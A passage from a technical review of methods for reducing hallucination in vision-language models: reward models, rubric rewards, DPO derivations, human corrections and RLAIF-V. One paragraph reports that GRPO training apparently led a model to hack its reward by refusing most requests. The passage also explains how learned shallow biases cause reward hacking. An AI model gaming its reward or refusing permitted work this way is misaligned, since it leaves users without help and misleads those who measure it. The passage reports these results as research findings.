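| R1-Reward | 85.7 | 71.9 |
| Proxy-GRM | 93.1 | 75.2 |

The MM-RLHF reward model got 85% of the pairs right on its own benchmark but did no better than chance here. A reward model can evidently learn the patterns of one dataset without learning to recognize hallucinations in general. Newer reward models do much better on this part, and Proxy-GRM, which writes its own criteria before it judges, gets 93% right.

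Other recent papers try to reduce the data or computation that reward models need. *MSRL* first trains them by reinforcement learning on text comparisons, after which they need much less data with images. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a model with 4 billion weights that scores several answers in a single pass. This is useful for methods such as GRPO, which compare a group of answers to the same question.

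A high benchmark score does not guarantee a useful training signal. Li and colleagues kept Qwen3-VL frozen and trained only a linear layer on the output of one of its intermediate layers. Without human comparisons, the reward model learned to prefer a real caption, such as one about two brown horses beside a red fence, to an altered copy in which the fence is blue. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. But two versions trained on different halves of the altered captions had similar benchmark accuracy, while their scores for judging hallucinations differed by 6.4 points.

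They then trained the linear layer on captions written by the policy itself, using automatic checks to label the errors. This version reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR compared with the original model, but it scored lower on every reward benchmark. Another version was trained on human captions paired with the policy's captions of the same images. It scored only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and, when selecting among 16 candidates, consistently chose captions with more hallucinations, apparently because it had learned differences in style and length. Developers should therefore test a reward model on the policy's own answers before training against it.

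Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, found a similar gap between judging answers and writing them. They trained Qwen3-VL models on 39,369 preference pairs with several methods, including their own, PrefMind, in which two copies of the model discuss which answer is better. At 4 billion weights, the models trained with PPO and GRPO picked the answer people preferred more often than PrefMind's did. But PrefMind raised the average over eight measures of answer quality by 2.4 points, while PPO raised it by 1.1 and GRPO lowered it slightly.

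GRPO seems to have led the model to hack the reward by refusing requests. On a benchmark of risky requests, the share of safe answers rose from 43.7% to 70.7%, while the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%. These tests do not measure hallucination, though refusals could lower the hallucination rate too.

### Rubric-based rewards

A rubric replaces the single overall judgement with a checklist for each question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

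r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y)

where x now includes the image, cₖ is one criterion, s is the answer's score on it and wₖ its weight.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses several leading models to draft a rubric for each image and question. Each criterion is essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. The judge gives an answer no, half or full credit on each criterion. For the question about the motorcycle rider's gender, an essential criterion with weight 3 might require the answer to say that nobody is riding, and an additional one with weight 1 might require it to say that the motorcycle is parked at the roadside. LLaVA-RLHF's answer, which mentioned the parked motorcycle but left open whether there was a rider, might get 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 points out of 4. The answer "a woman" would get 0 points.

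Rubrics made Qwen3-VL-30B, a mid-sized open model, a better judge without any training. Its average accuracy on five preference benchmarks rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%. Asking it to reason step by step without a rubric lowered accuracy to 69.2%. Rubric scores were also used to select preference pairs from the policy's own answers, and training on these pairs raised the policy's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and science questions from 81.1 to 82.7. Training on pairs selected only by whether the final answer was correct lowered the average to 75.8.

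Using rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning is riskier. When a judge only evaluates a fixed set of answers, its mistakes add noise, but a policy in training can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Huawei, therefore uses a program to score criteria that have a checkable value. A language model extracts the value, such as a time or a position, from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct value, because it might copy it. For the remaining criteria, a language model judges the answer against a written reference. It does not see the image, because it might give credit for facts that are in the image but missing from the answer. An answer that fails any essential criterion receives a reward of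 zero.

On three training sets, this method beat rewards based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, documents, charts and counting, but none measures invented details in descriptions.

Such a rubric can miss hallucinations because it lists what an answer should contain. A judge without the image can't penalize an invented chair if neither the criteria nor the reference text mentions chairs. The rubric can also encourage the policy to guess. If naming the café is an essential criterion, an answer that describes the sign as illegible gets the same zero as a wrong name, unless the rubric gives credit for saying that the sign can't be read.

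## Correcting answers and training on the corrections directly

An annotator's ranking of two whole answers doesn't show which words made one worse. If a 60-word description puts one chair in the wrong place, training treats all 60 words as part of the worse answer. Annotators can give more precise feedback by marking the false passages or rewriting them, and developers can train on either the marks or the rewrites without a separate reward model.

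### Marking errors without correcting them

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built the M-HalDetect dataset from marked image descriptions. InstructBLIP described 4,000 COCO photographs four times each. Ten annotators, who had scored at least 85% on practice tasks, then labelled the passages of each description as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. Analysis means interpretation that nobody can check against the picture, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. Unmarked words counted as accurate. The newer guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) are stricter about where an error begins and ends, and have annotators highlight only the characters that would have to change to make the answer correct.

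M-HalDetect contains no preference pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues adapted DPO to work on single passages. For a passage s that follows the text t, they compare its probability under the policy and the reference model:

r = log π(s | v, x, t) − log π_ref(s | v, x, t)

where v is the image and x the question. The loss is −log σ(βr) for an accurate passage and −log σ(−βr) for an inaccurate one, with β = 0.5. At the start, r is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training cuts the probability of an inaccurate passage to a tenth, r is −2.3 and the loss falls to 0.27.

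People then checked descriptions of 50 new photographs. The share of truthful content, excluding analysis, rose from 71% to 83%, so the hallucinated share fell by 41%, from 29% to 17%. Generating 64 descriptions with the original model and using a reward model to choose the best one gave 87%, but this multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise.

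These results come from a version of the loss that ignored analysis passages. When the loss treated analysis as an error too, truthfulness was 70%, no better than before training. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that making this sentence less likely led the model to keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe.

Marking an error also doesn't give the model a correct answer to learn from. Suppose the model writes that a clock shows ten past four, and the annotator marks the time as wrong. Training lowers the probability of that time, but the loss falls by the same amount whether the probability moves to the correct time, another wrong time or a sentence that leaves the time out.

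### Corrected answers as preference pairs

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, whose language model has 13 billion weights, and had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments. Each corrected answer forms a preference pair with the original. The answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

Wrong or invented objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, followed by errors in position (20.3%) and number (16.5%). Errors in attributes make up 10.0%, actions 5.3%, and everything else 6.8%.

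To explain why corrections should teach more than rankings, Yu and colleagues split the difference Y between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ

Yₚ is what people actually prefer, such as an accurate count. Yₛ is a shallow bias that correlates with the preference in the data, such as a tendency for preferred answers to be longer. Learning Yₛ leads to reward hacking. Yₙ is noise from wording, such as "sofa" in one answer and "couch" in the other. It doesn't push the model in a particular direction, but it increases the data needed to learn Yₚ. Two separately written answers usually differ in all three ways, while a correction changes little besides Yₚ.

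However, some shallow bias can remain. If annotators mostly fix invented objects by deleting them, the preferred answers will be shorter and name fewer things, and the model can learn to answer the same way.

Corrections can also teach the model to guess, as imitation learning can, because an annotator who can read a clock in the image will write the correct time even when the model's image tokens don't capture it. Rankings carry less of this risk, and marking errors carries none because the annotator adds no new details.

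Yu and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this when they fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with a hallucination on their human test rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. Corrected answers require much less of the model, since it wrote most of the words in them.

The evidence that corrections are more efficient than rankings is less conclusive. Muffin hallucinated about as often after training on 200 corrections as after training on 2,200 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. But those comparisons were between another model's answers, while the corrections were edits of Muffin's own, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of correcting from the benefit of using the model's own answers. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on the Muffin corrections, its hallucination rate fell by only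 5.9% in relative terms. Even a correction of the model's own answer contains words that the model might never have written, an objection discussed in the next section.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same goal as PPO. For one image and question, that goal is to maximize a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

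To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, for example, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by e² = 7.4. Solving this definition for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we put this expression into the sum, it becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

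Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*.

Nobody can compute Z, because it adds up a term for every answer the model could possibly write. But the reward model's loss in the previous section used only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

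L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₀) / π_ref(y₀))])

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₀ the rejected one. The term β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plays the part of the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

DPO needs two models instead of PPO's four, and the policy doesn't need to generate any answers during training. The reference model's probabilities never change, so the software can compute them once at the start. But the derivation assumes that people's choices follow the σ formula. It also describes the best possible policy, which training on 1,400 pairs may not reach.

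### One pair in numbers

Suppose the model wrote that a cat's paws are tucked under its chest, and the annotator changed this to say they are stretched out in front. The table shows invented log-probabilities for the two answers before training and for two possible outcomes of training, with β = 0.5.

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer | −14.0 | −13.4 | −14.5 |
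| Original answer | −12.0 | −13.0 | −14.1 |
| Difference in implicit reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. In outcome A, the corrected answer has gained 0.6 and the original has lost 1.0. The difference between their implicit rewards is 0.5 × (0.6 + 1.0) = 0.8, and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.37. The size of the next step depends on σ(−0.8) = 0.31, down from 0.5 at the start, so DPO makes smaller updates for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

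The wrong answer began 7.4 times as probable as the corrected one and is still 1.5 times as probable. The loss measures only the change in this ratio since the start. In this example, the corrected answer becomes more probable than the original only when the loss falls below 0.31.

Outcome B has the same loss, but training has made the corrected answer less probable. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be right or wrong. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this effect in text-only models and called it likelihood displacement. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

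According to their analysis, displacement is more likely when the model's internal vectors for the two answers are more similar. Simple overlap in wording did not predict displacement in their tests, which did not include images. Correction pairs are still worth checking, because a corrected answer repeats most of the original's words. A developer can check for displacement by recording the log-probability of the preferred answers during training, as well as the loss.

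### Giving the corrected words more weight

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer with equal weight. Yu and colleagues argue that the corrected tokens reveal more about people's judgement than the rest. In their version, dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), the score of an answer is

(1/N) [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ × number of corrected tokens

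This score replaces log π(y) in the DPO loss, for both the policy and the reference model. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. If an answer has 10 tokens and 2 are corrected, N is 8 + 5 × 2 = 18. The corrected tokens then make up 10/18 = 56% of the weight in the score, compared with 20% in ordinary DPO. Dividing by N keeps longer answers from getting a larger total.

Ordinary DPO already focuses on the corrections to some extent. Both answers in a pair are identical up to the first correction, so the log-probabilities of those opening tokens cancel in the loss. Matching words after that point don't cancel exactly because the text before them differs, but they may still contribute little to the difference. Giving the corrected words extra weight therefore adds less than it otherwise would.

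Dividing by N also turns a sum into an average, which makes the differences between answers' scores much smaller. With the same β, this weakens the pull towards the reference model, so DDPO differs from ordinary DPO in more than its emphasis on corrected words.

### What RLHF-V achieved

The preference training took seven passes over the data and less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. Yu and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, whereas most projects freeze the vision encoder at this stage. Training the encoder may not make much difference. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train LLaVA-1.6 on a later version of the same dataset. The model invented objects in 10.1% of its descriptions when they trained the encoder and 11.0% when they froze it.

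The table shows the share of answers with each type of hallucination on MHumanEval, Yu and colleagues' human-checked test of 146 answers.

| Training | Objects (%) | Positions (%) | Numbers (%) | Any type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
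| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in answers with object hallucinations, from 33.6% to 21.9%, or from 49 answers to 32. The share of answers with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%. GPT-4V had a similar rate of object hallucinations to the trained model (22.6%) but a lower overall rate (45.9%).

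Yu and colleagues write that the model became more trustworthy without losing helpfulness, but its LLaVA-Bench scores were mixed. Conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, while detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that little of the drop in hallucination comes from models saying less. When they applied ordinary DPO to a Muffin model that Yu and colleagues had already fine-tuned on VQAv2, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 32.1% to 26.5%, while coverage of visible objects fell only from 48.3% to 46.9%. For LLaVA-1.6, the share fell from 48.6% to 38.9% and coverage stayed at 61.0%.

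The dataset grew to about 5,700 corrections in January 2024, according to the project's code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*. It includes answers from several models and pictures of artworks, landmarks and text. The developers of MiniCPM-V 2.0 used it to train their model.

### Objects that usually appear together

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the trained model still hallucinates objects because they fit the scene. They identified the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of COCO scene (living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets) and compared the hallucination rate for those objects in the matching scene with the rate across the whole benchmark. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together should hallucinate a toothbrush more often in bathrooms than elsewhere.

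The table gives averages over the four scenes, calculated from their results. The last two columns give the same increase in percentage points and as a percentage of the overall rate.

| Model | All photographs (%) | Matching scene (%) | Increase (points) | Relative increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 9.2 | 42 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3 | 23.5 | 5.2 | 28 |
| Qwen-VL | 21.2 | 26.2 | 5.0 | 23 |
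| RLHF-V | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43 |
| GPT-4V | 5.7 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 88 |

RLHF-V has the smallest increase in points, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that corrections teach a model where reasonable generalization ends. But when a model rarely invents these objects, even a large relative increase is small in points, and RLHF-V's rate rises proportionally as much as LLaVA-1.5's and more than LLaVA-RLHF's. The comparison also leaves out the original Muffin, so it can't show what training changed. The test shows that RLHF-V seldom invents common objects, even in scenes where they would fit, but it is weak evidence that the model depends less on the scene when it does invent one.

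### Where the improvement came from

RLHF-V combines several changes, and the human test gives a rough estimate of each one's contribution. Before the preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs with short answers written by people. They hoped accurate answers would counteract the errors in Muffin's earlier, partly machine-written training data.

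The number of answers with a hallucination fell from 109 to 95 after fine-tuning on VQAv2, to 84 with ordinary DPO on the corrections, and to 81 with the weighted version. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, before any preference training, therefore accounted for half of the total drop of 28. Ordinary DPO accounted for 11 more, and the weighting for only 3, which could easily be due to chance.

The pattern is different for object hallucinations alone. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 didn't reduce them, while ordinary DPO cut the number of answers containing them from 50 to 32. Adding the weighting didn't reduce that number further. With it, six fewer answers had position errors and four more had number errors, but these differences could be due to chance. The advertised 34.8% reduction therefore comes from the corrections rather than the new loss.

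Fine-tuning on VQAv2 seems to matter more on Object HalBench, the automatic test of invented objects in descriptions. Yu and colleagues report scores of 50.5% for the original Muffin and 12.2% for RLHF-V. Fu and colleagues measured 21.5% for the version fine-tuned on VQAv2, so about three quarters of the fall may have come from that step. This is hard to reconcile with the human test, where the same step left object errors unchanged. Training on very short answers may have made the model's descriptions shorter, which would lower the automatic score, but we would need the lengths to know. The discrepancy may also arise because the two groups ran their tests separately.

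In Fu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO then brought the rate down to 13.1%, close to RLHF-V's 12.2%. They used more corrections than Yu and colleagues, so this isn't an exact comparison of the two losses, but it again suggests that the weighting matters little.

The best evidence for weighting comes from Fu and colleagues' own method, CHiP, which adds several terms to the DPO loss. One of them gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the two answers. Without it, LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.9% to 8.6%, or about 11 more descriptions out of 300. But removing the term also weakens the overall preference loss, so losing the extra weight on corrected words may not be what caused the increase.

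In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,386 existing pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that gives more weight to rejected answers with more serious errors. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.0% to 37.7% with ordinary DPO and to 38.0% with the weighted version. If the test used the usual 300 descriptions, the two results differ by only one description. Both models also mentioned slightly fewer of the visible objects on AMBER, about 50% compared with 51.7% before training.

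A developer with a limited budget should therefore prioritize good corrections over a more complicated loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this, finding that the quality of the preferred answers affects the result more than the quality of the rejected ones. This finding also favors paying annotators to write the correct text instead of only marking errors. Training on corrections, even with extra weight on them, doesn't force the model to use the image, so later methods such as mDPO add a comparison between images.

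### How random cropping taught errors

Developers often crop training images at random to make the training data more varied. This works well when the label stays true of whatever part of the picture is kept, as "cat" does for most crops of a cat. A detailed description covers the whole image, so it may not stay true of a crop.

Suppose a photograph is 1,000 pixels wide, with a dog in the leftmost 100 pixels, and the software keeps a random strip 800 pixels wide. The strip can start anywhere from 0 to 200 pixels from the left, so it misses the dog completely half the time. The training text still mentions a dog, so the loss makes the word "dog" more probable given image tokens from a crop without one. Cropping can also reduce four chairs to three, or move a vase from the centre of the image to the edge, while the text stays the same.

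Cropping an image can even reverse the label in a preference pair. If the model reports one dog in an image that shows two, the annotator corrects the number to two. If a crop then cuts out the second dog, training rewards "two" and penalizes "one", although "one" is now correct.

Yu and colleagues left cropping out of their training and tested the effect of putting it back. Answers with position errors rose from 11 to 20, and answers with any hallucination rose from 81 to 87. Answers with object errors fell from 32 to 27, contrary to what the example of the dog would suggest. The changes in object errors and in the total are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 80.0% to 77.1%, which is firmer evidence of harm because that test has over 100,000 questions. However, VQAv2 measures whether short answers are correct, not whether the model invents details.

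*Hallu-PI* (2024) found that models also hallucinate more when users give them cropped images. Leaving crops out of training may not fix this, because the model still has to describe an incomplete scene. To keep training text accurate, developers can resize the whole image instead of cropping it, or check that every statement in the text still holds for the part that remains.

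## Preference pairs made by models instead of people

Having people rank or correct answers is slow and expensive, so many developers have a model build the preference pairs instead. The model may write the answers, correct them or choose between them, and the results depend heavily on which of these it does.

### Three ways to build a pair

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sort the methods by where the two answers come from. POVID and HALVA start from a good answer and add errors to it. For example, given a correct description of a sofa by a window, a model such as GPT-4V might add a wooden chair, and the altered text becomes the rejected answer. The rejected answer is certain to contain an error because the developers put it there. But the model being trained may never have been likely to mention a chair in that scene.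 In that case, learning to avoid the chair changes little, and the model keeps making its usual errors.

HA-DPO and HSA-DPO start from the model's own answer and have a stronger model find and fix the errors, much as human annotators did for RLHF-V. HA-DPO uses GPT-4, and HSA-DPO uses GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The rejected answer therefore contains the model's own mistakes, but the preferred answer contains words from another model.

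*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes both answers in each pair from the model being trained and uses a judge model only to decide which has fewer errors. The name stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, although the training uses DPO.

VLFeedback is a dataset of about 80,000 examples in which several models of differing ability wrote the answers and GPT-4V rated them. Silkie, a version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained on this dataset, invented objects in 27.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, down from 40.4% before this training.

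*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) also compares these methods. The table shows three groups' reported results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Object HalBench, measured as the share of descriptions with an invented object.

| Method | Yu and colleagues (%) | Yang and colleagues (%) | Nam and Jeong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.3 |
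| POVID | 48.1 | 50.7 | 31.6 |
| HALVA | not tested | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9 | 54.0 | 39.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 16.0 | 8.6 |

The figures for POVID and HA-DPO differ by 15 points or more between groups, so only comparisons within a column are very informative. RLAIF-V performs far better than the other methods in every column.

### How RLAIF-V scores an answer

The model first answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings but different random seeds. The answers therefore share a style, and better ones should differ from worse ones mostly in content. A language model then splits each answer into individual claims, leaving out opinions. The software turns each claim into a yes/no question. The judge, an open vision-language model, receives the image and the question and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no".

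Suppose the model describes a photograph like this: "The tower has a clock that reads around 11:20. Two people stand below it, and the scene feels peaceful." The last remark is an opinion, which leaves three claims. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Question for the judge | Yes | No | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tower have a clock? | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepted |
| Does the clock read around 11:20? | 0.30 | 0.65 | rejected |
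| Do two people stand below the tower? | 0.80 | 0.17 | accepted |

An answer starts at 0 and loses one point for each rejected claim, so this one scores −1. If another sampled answer gives the time as ten past four and the judge accepts all its claims, that answer scores 0 and becomes the preferred one in a pair with the first.

A third sample that mentions only the tower and its clock would also score 0, because detail doesn't raise the score. Yu and colleagues keep training from favouring short answers by dropping pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word. A long, vague answer can still score higher than a long, specific one.

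The procedure uses at most two pairs per prompt and runs four times, each time with 4,000 prompts and fresh answers from the latest version of the model. Without fresh answers, later rounds would train the model on data from an outdated version of itself.

An open model can judge single claims much more easily than a whole answer. Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches, and also tested a smaller judge and the same amount of data from VLFeedback. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs in which people found the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one.

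| Source of the labels | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one overall score | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 |

Ties count as agreement, so even random labels could agree with people more than 50% of the time, and the overall scores may have been little better than random. Training on those scores left the hallucination rate almost unchanged at 54.5%. VLFeedback's labels agreed with people slightly more often than the smaller judge's but led to a worse result, perhaps because VLFeedback's answers came from other models.

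### Results and side effects

In the main experiment, LLaVA-NeXT-34B judged the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, while OmniLMM-12B judged its own. The table shows the share of answers with a hallucination before and after training. People checked the answers on MHumanEval, and GPT-4 checked those on MMHal-Bench.

| Model | Object HalBench (%) | MHumanEval (%) | MMHal-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 | 63.5 → 32.3 |
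| OmniLMM-12B | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 | 36.5 → 32.3 |

The smaller model's relative improvement was 81% on invented objects but only 34% on MHumanEval, which counts every kind of error. Nearly half of its answers on MHumanEval still contained a hallucination, but it did better than its judge, which hallucinated in 53.4% of answers. A judge that makes such errors can still be useful because checking a claim is easier than writing a description without mistakes. This would also explain how OmniLMM-12B could learn from its own judgments. Its improvement on MHumanEval amounts to 25 answers out of 146, too many to attribute to chance.

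Yu and colleagues report that general ability rose slightly, from 33.3 to 35.4 on MMStar. Nam and Jeong also found a small rise on MMStar, but scores fell from 61.9 to 42.4 on CV-Bench, a test of visual perception, and from 46.8 to 35.1 on HallusionBench. Testing only descriptions would not have revealed either fall.

The trained model can also select among its own answers. Yu and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt, divided each answer's implicit reward (a quantity from the derivation of DPO) by its number of tokens, and kept the answer with the highest result. This lowered the hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 44.5% to 39.7% but took 32 times as much compute as generating a single answer.

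### Use in the MiniCPM models

Yao and colleagues made RLAIF-V part of the regular training for MiniCPM-V, the family of models for phones. For MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, they sampled ten answers per prompt, had Llama-3-8B split them into claims and used LLaVA-NeXT-34B as the judge. Training on the resulting 6,000 pairs reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 13.1% to 10.3%, while the average over 11 general benchmarks rose from 64.5 to 65.1. If the test used the usual 300 descriptions, the improvement amounts to about eight descriptions, which could be chance. The model had already learned from much better data than LLaVA-1.5 had, so it had less room to improve.

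Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, extended RLAIF-V to video and used its claim checks to filter the long reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning. On Object HalBench, their model invented objects in 9.3% of descriptions, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.3% for InternVL3-8B. They credit the RLAIF-V stage, but the models differ in many other ways, and only MiniCPM-V 4.5 reasoned before answering.

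*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model that also handles live audio and video. Its training ended with RLAIF-V. The developers write that what the model learned from still images also reduced hallucination in live use, but they give no figure. On MMHal-Bench, the model hallucinated in 24.3% of its answers, compared with 29.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 23.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

MiniCPM-V 4.6, released in May 2026, is the latest model in the series, according to OpenSQZ's *MiniCPM-V 4.6*. The model card, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4.6*, lists RLAIF-V among the team's related projects but does not specify whether this model was trained with it.

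### Whether the model has to write the preferred answer itself

Yang and colleagues attribute RLAIF-V's lead to its use of on-policy data, meaning data the model would have been likely to produce before preference training. RLAIF-V's answers are on-policy because the model wrote them. A correction by GPT-4V or a human annotator may be off-policy, even if it changes only a few words.

Yang and colleagues start their argument from the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. An answer with probability q under the reference model and p under the policy adds p log(p/q) to the KL divergence. If p stays fixed and q shrinks towards zero, this term grows without limit. They conclude that a policy can "never" learn a preferred answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero.

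The penalty doesn't entirely rule out answers that the reference model almost never gives. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the answer's probability under the reference model. If q is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, raising the answer's probability to 1% adds 0.01 × (60 − 4.6) ≈ 0.55 to the divergence. With β = 0.1, that lowers the penalized reward by 0.055 points. The best policy under this penalty multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰ for each extra point of reward, so an advantage of six points would cancel out the e⁻⁶⁰.

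The probability of a whole answer is also a poor test of whether it is on-policy. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 55%, the whole answer has a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰, yet the model could easily have written it. An off-policy correction differs in having a few very improbable tokens. The average log-probability per token, which Yang and colleagues use in their measurements, is a better test, although averaging can hide a single improbable word.

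The second part of their argument, about how DPO learns, holds up better. DPO's updates shrink once the preferred answer has gained enough probability relative to the rejected one, even if it started out far less probable. Suppose a correction has a log-probability of −90 and the model's own answer −50. If training raises the correction to −60 and leaves the other unchanged, the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × 30 = 3. The factor that scales the updates has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so training has almost stopped. But the correction is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less probable than the original answer, so the model would hardly ever write it.

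Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of the revised text, though other settings may have contributed. In their full method, supervised fine-tuning changed the model much more than DPO did, but it also started from a learning rate 20 times as high.

Other experiments support a weaker version of the claim, that a model learns something from off-policy answers but less than it learns from its own. Nam and Jeong used the same method to build preference pairs from different models' answers and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set. They averaged five hallucination rates from Object HalBench and AMBER.

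| Model that wrote both answers | Average hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.7 |

All three stronger models wrote useful pairs, but the weak model's own answers worked far better. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the prompts from RLHF-V. The model invented objects in 28.5% of descriptions after training on human corrections of other models' answers, but in only 10.1% after training on pairs of its own answers. When they paired its own rejected answers with the human-written text as the preferred answers, the rate was 25.7%.

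Some results fit the argument against off-policy data less well. Pairs from OmniLMM-12B also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and early MiniCPM-V models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM-12B itself. HSA-DPO trains on corrections from a stronger model, yet Nam and Jeong report that on LLaVA-1.5-13B it has a lower hallucination rate on Object HalBench (5.0%) than the method Yang and colleagues designed to solve the off-policy problem (6.0%).

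### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Using only the model's own answers has a drawback too, because both answers in a pair can contain the same error. If the model makes a particular mistake in a share q of its samples, two samples differ on it with probability

2q(1 − q)

which is 50% for q = 0.5 but only 18% for q = 0.9 and 2% for q = 0.99. When both answers contain the mistake, it lowers both scores equally, even if the judge spots it. The most stubborn errors therefore produce the fewest useful pairs, whereas a correction can remove them directly.

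Yang and colleagues designed OPA-DPO to combine the accuracy of corrections with the benefits of on-policy data. The model answers a prompt, and GPT-4V rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. The developers fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and on a separate set of good answers, which makes both more probable. They then run DPO, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Their DPO loss also includes a comparison between images, which the next section covers.

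They used 4,800 examples. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show what each step contributed.

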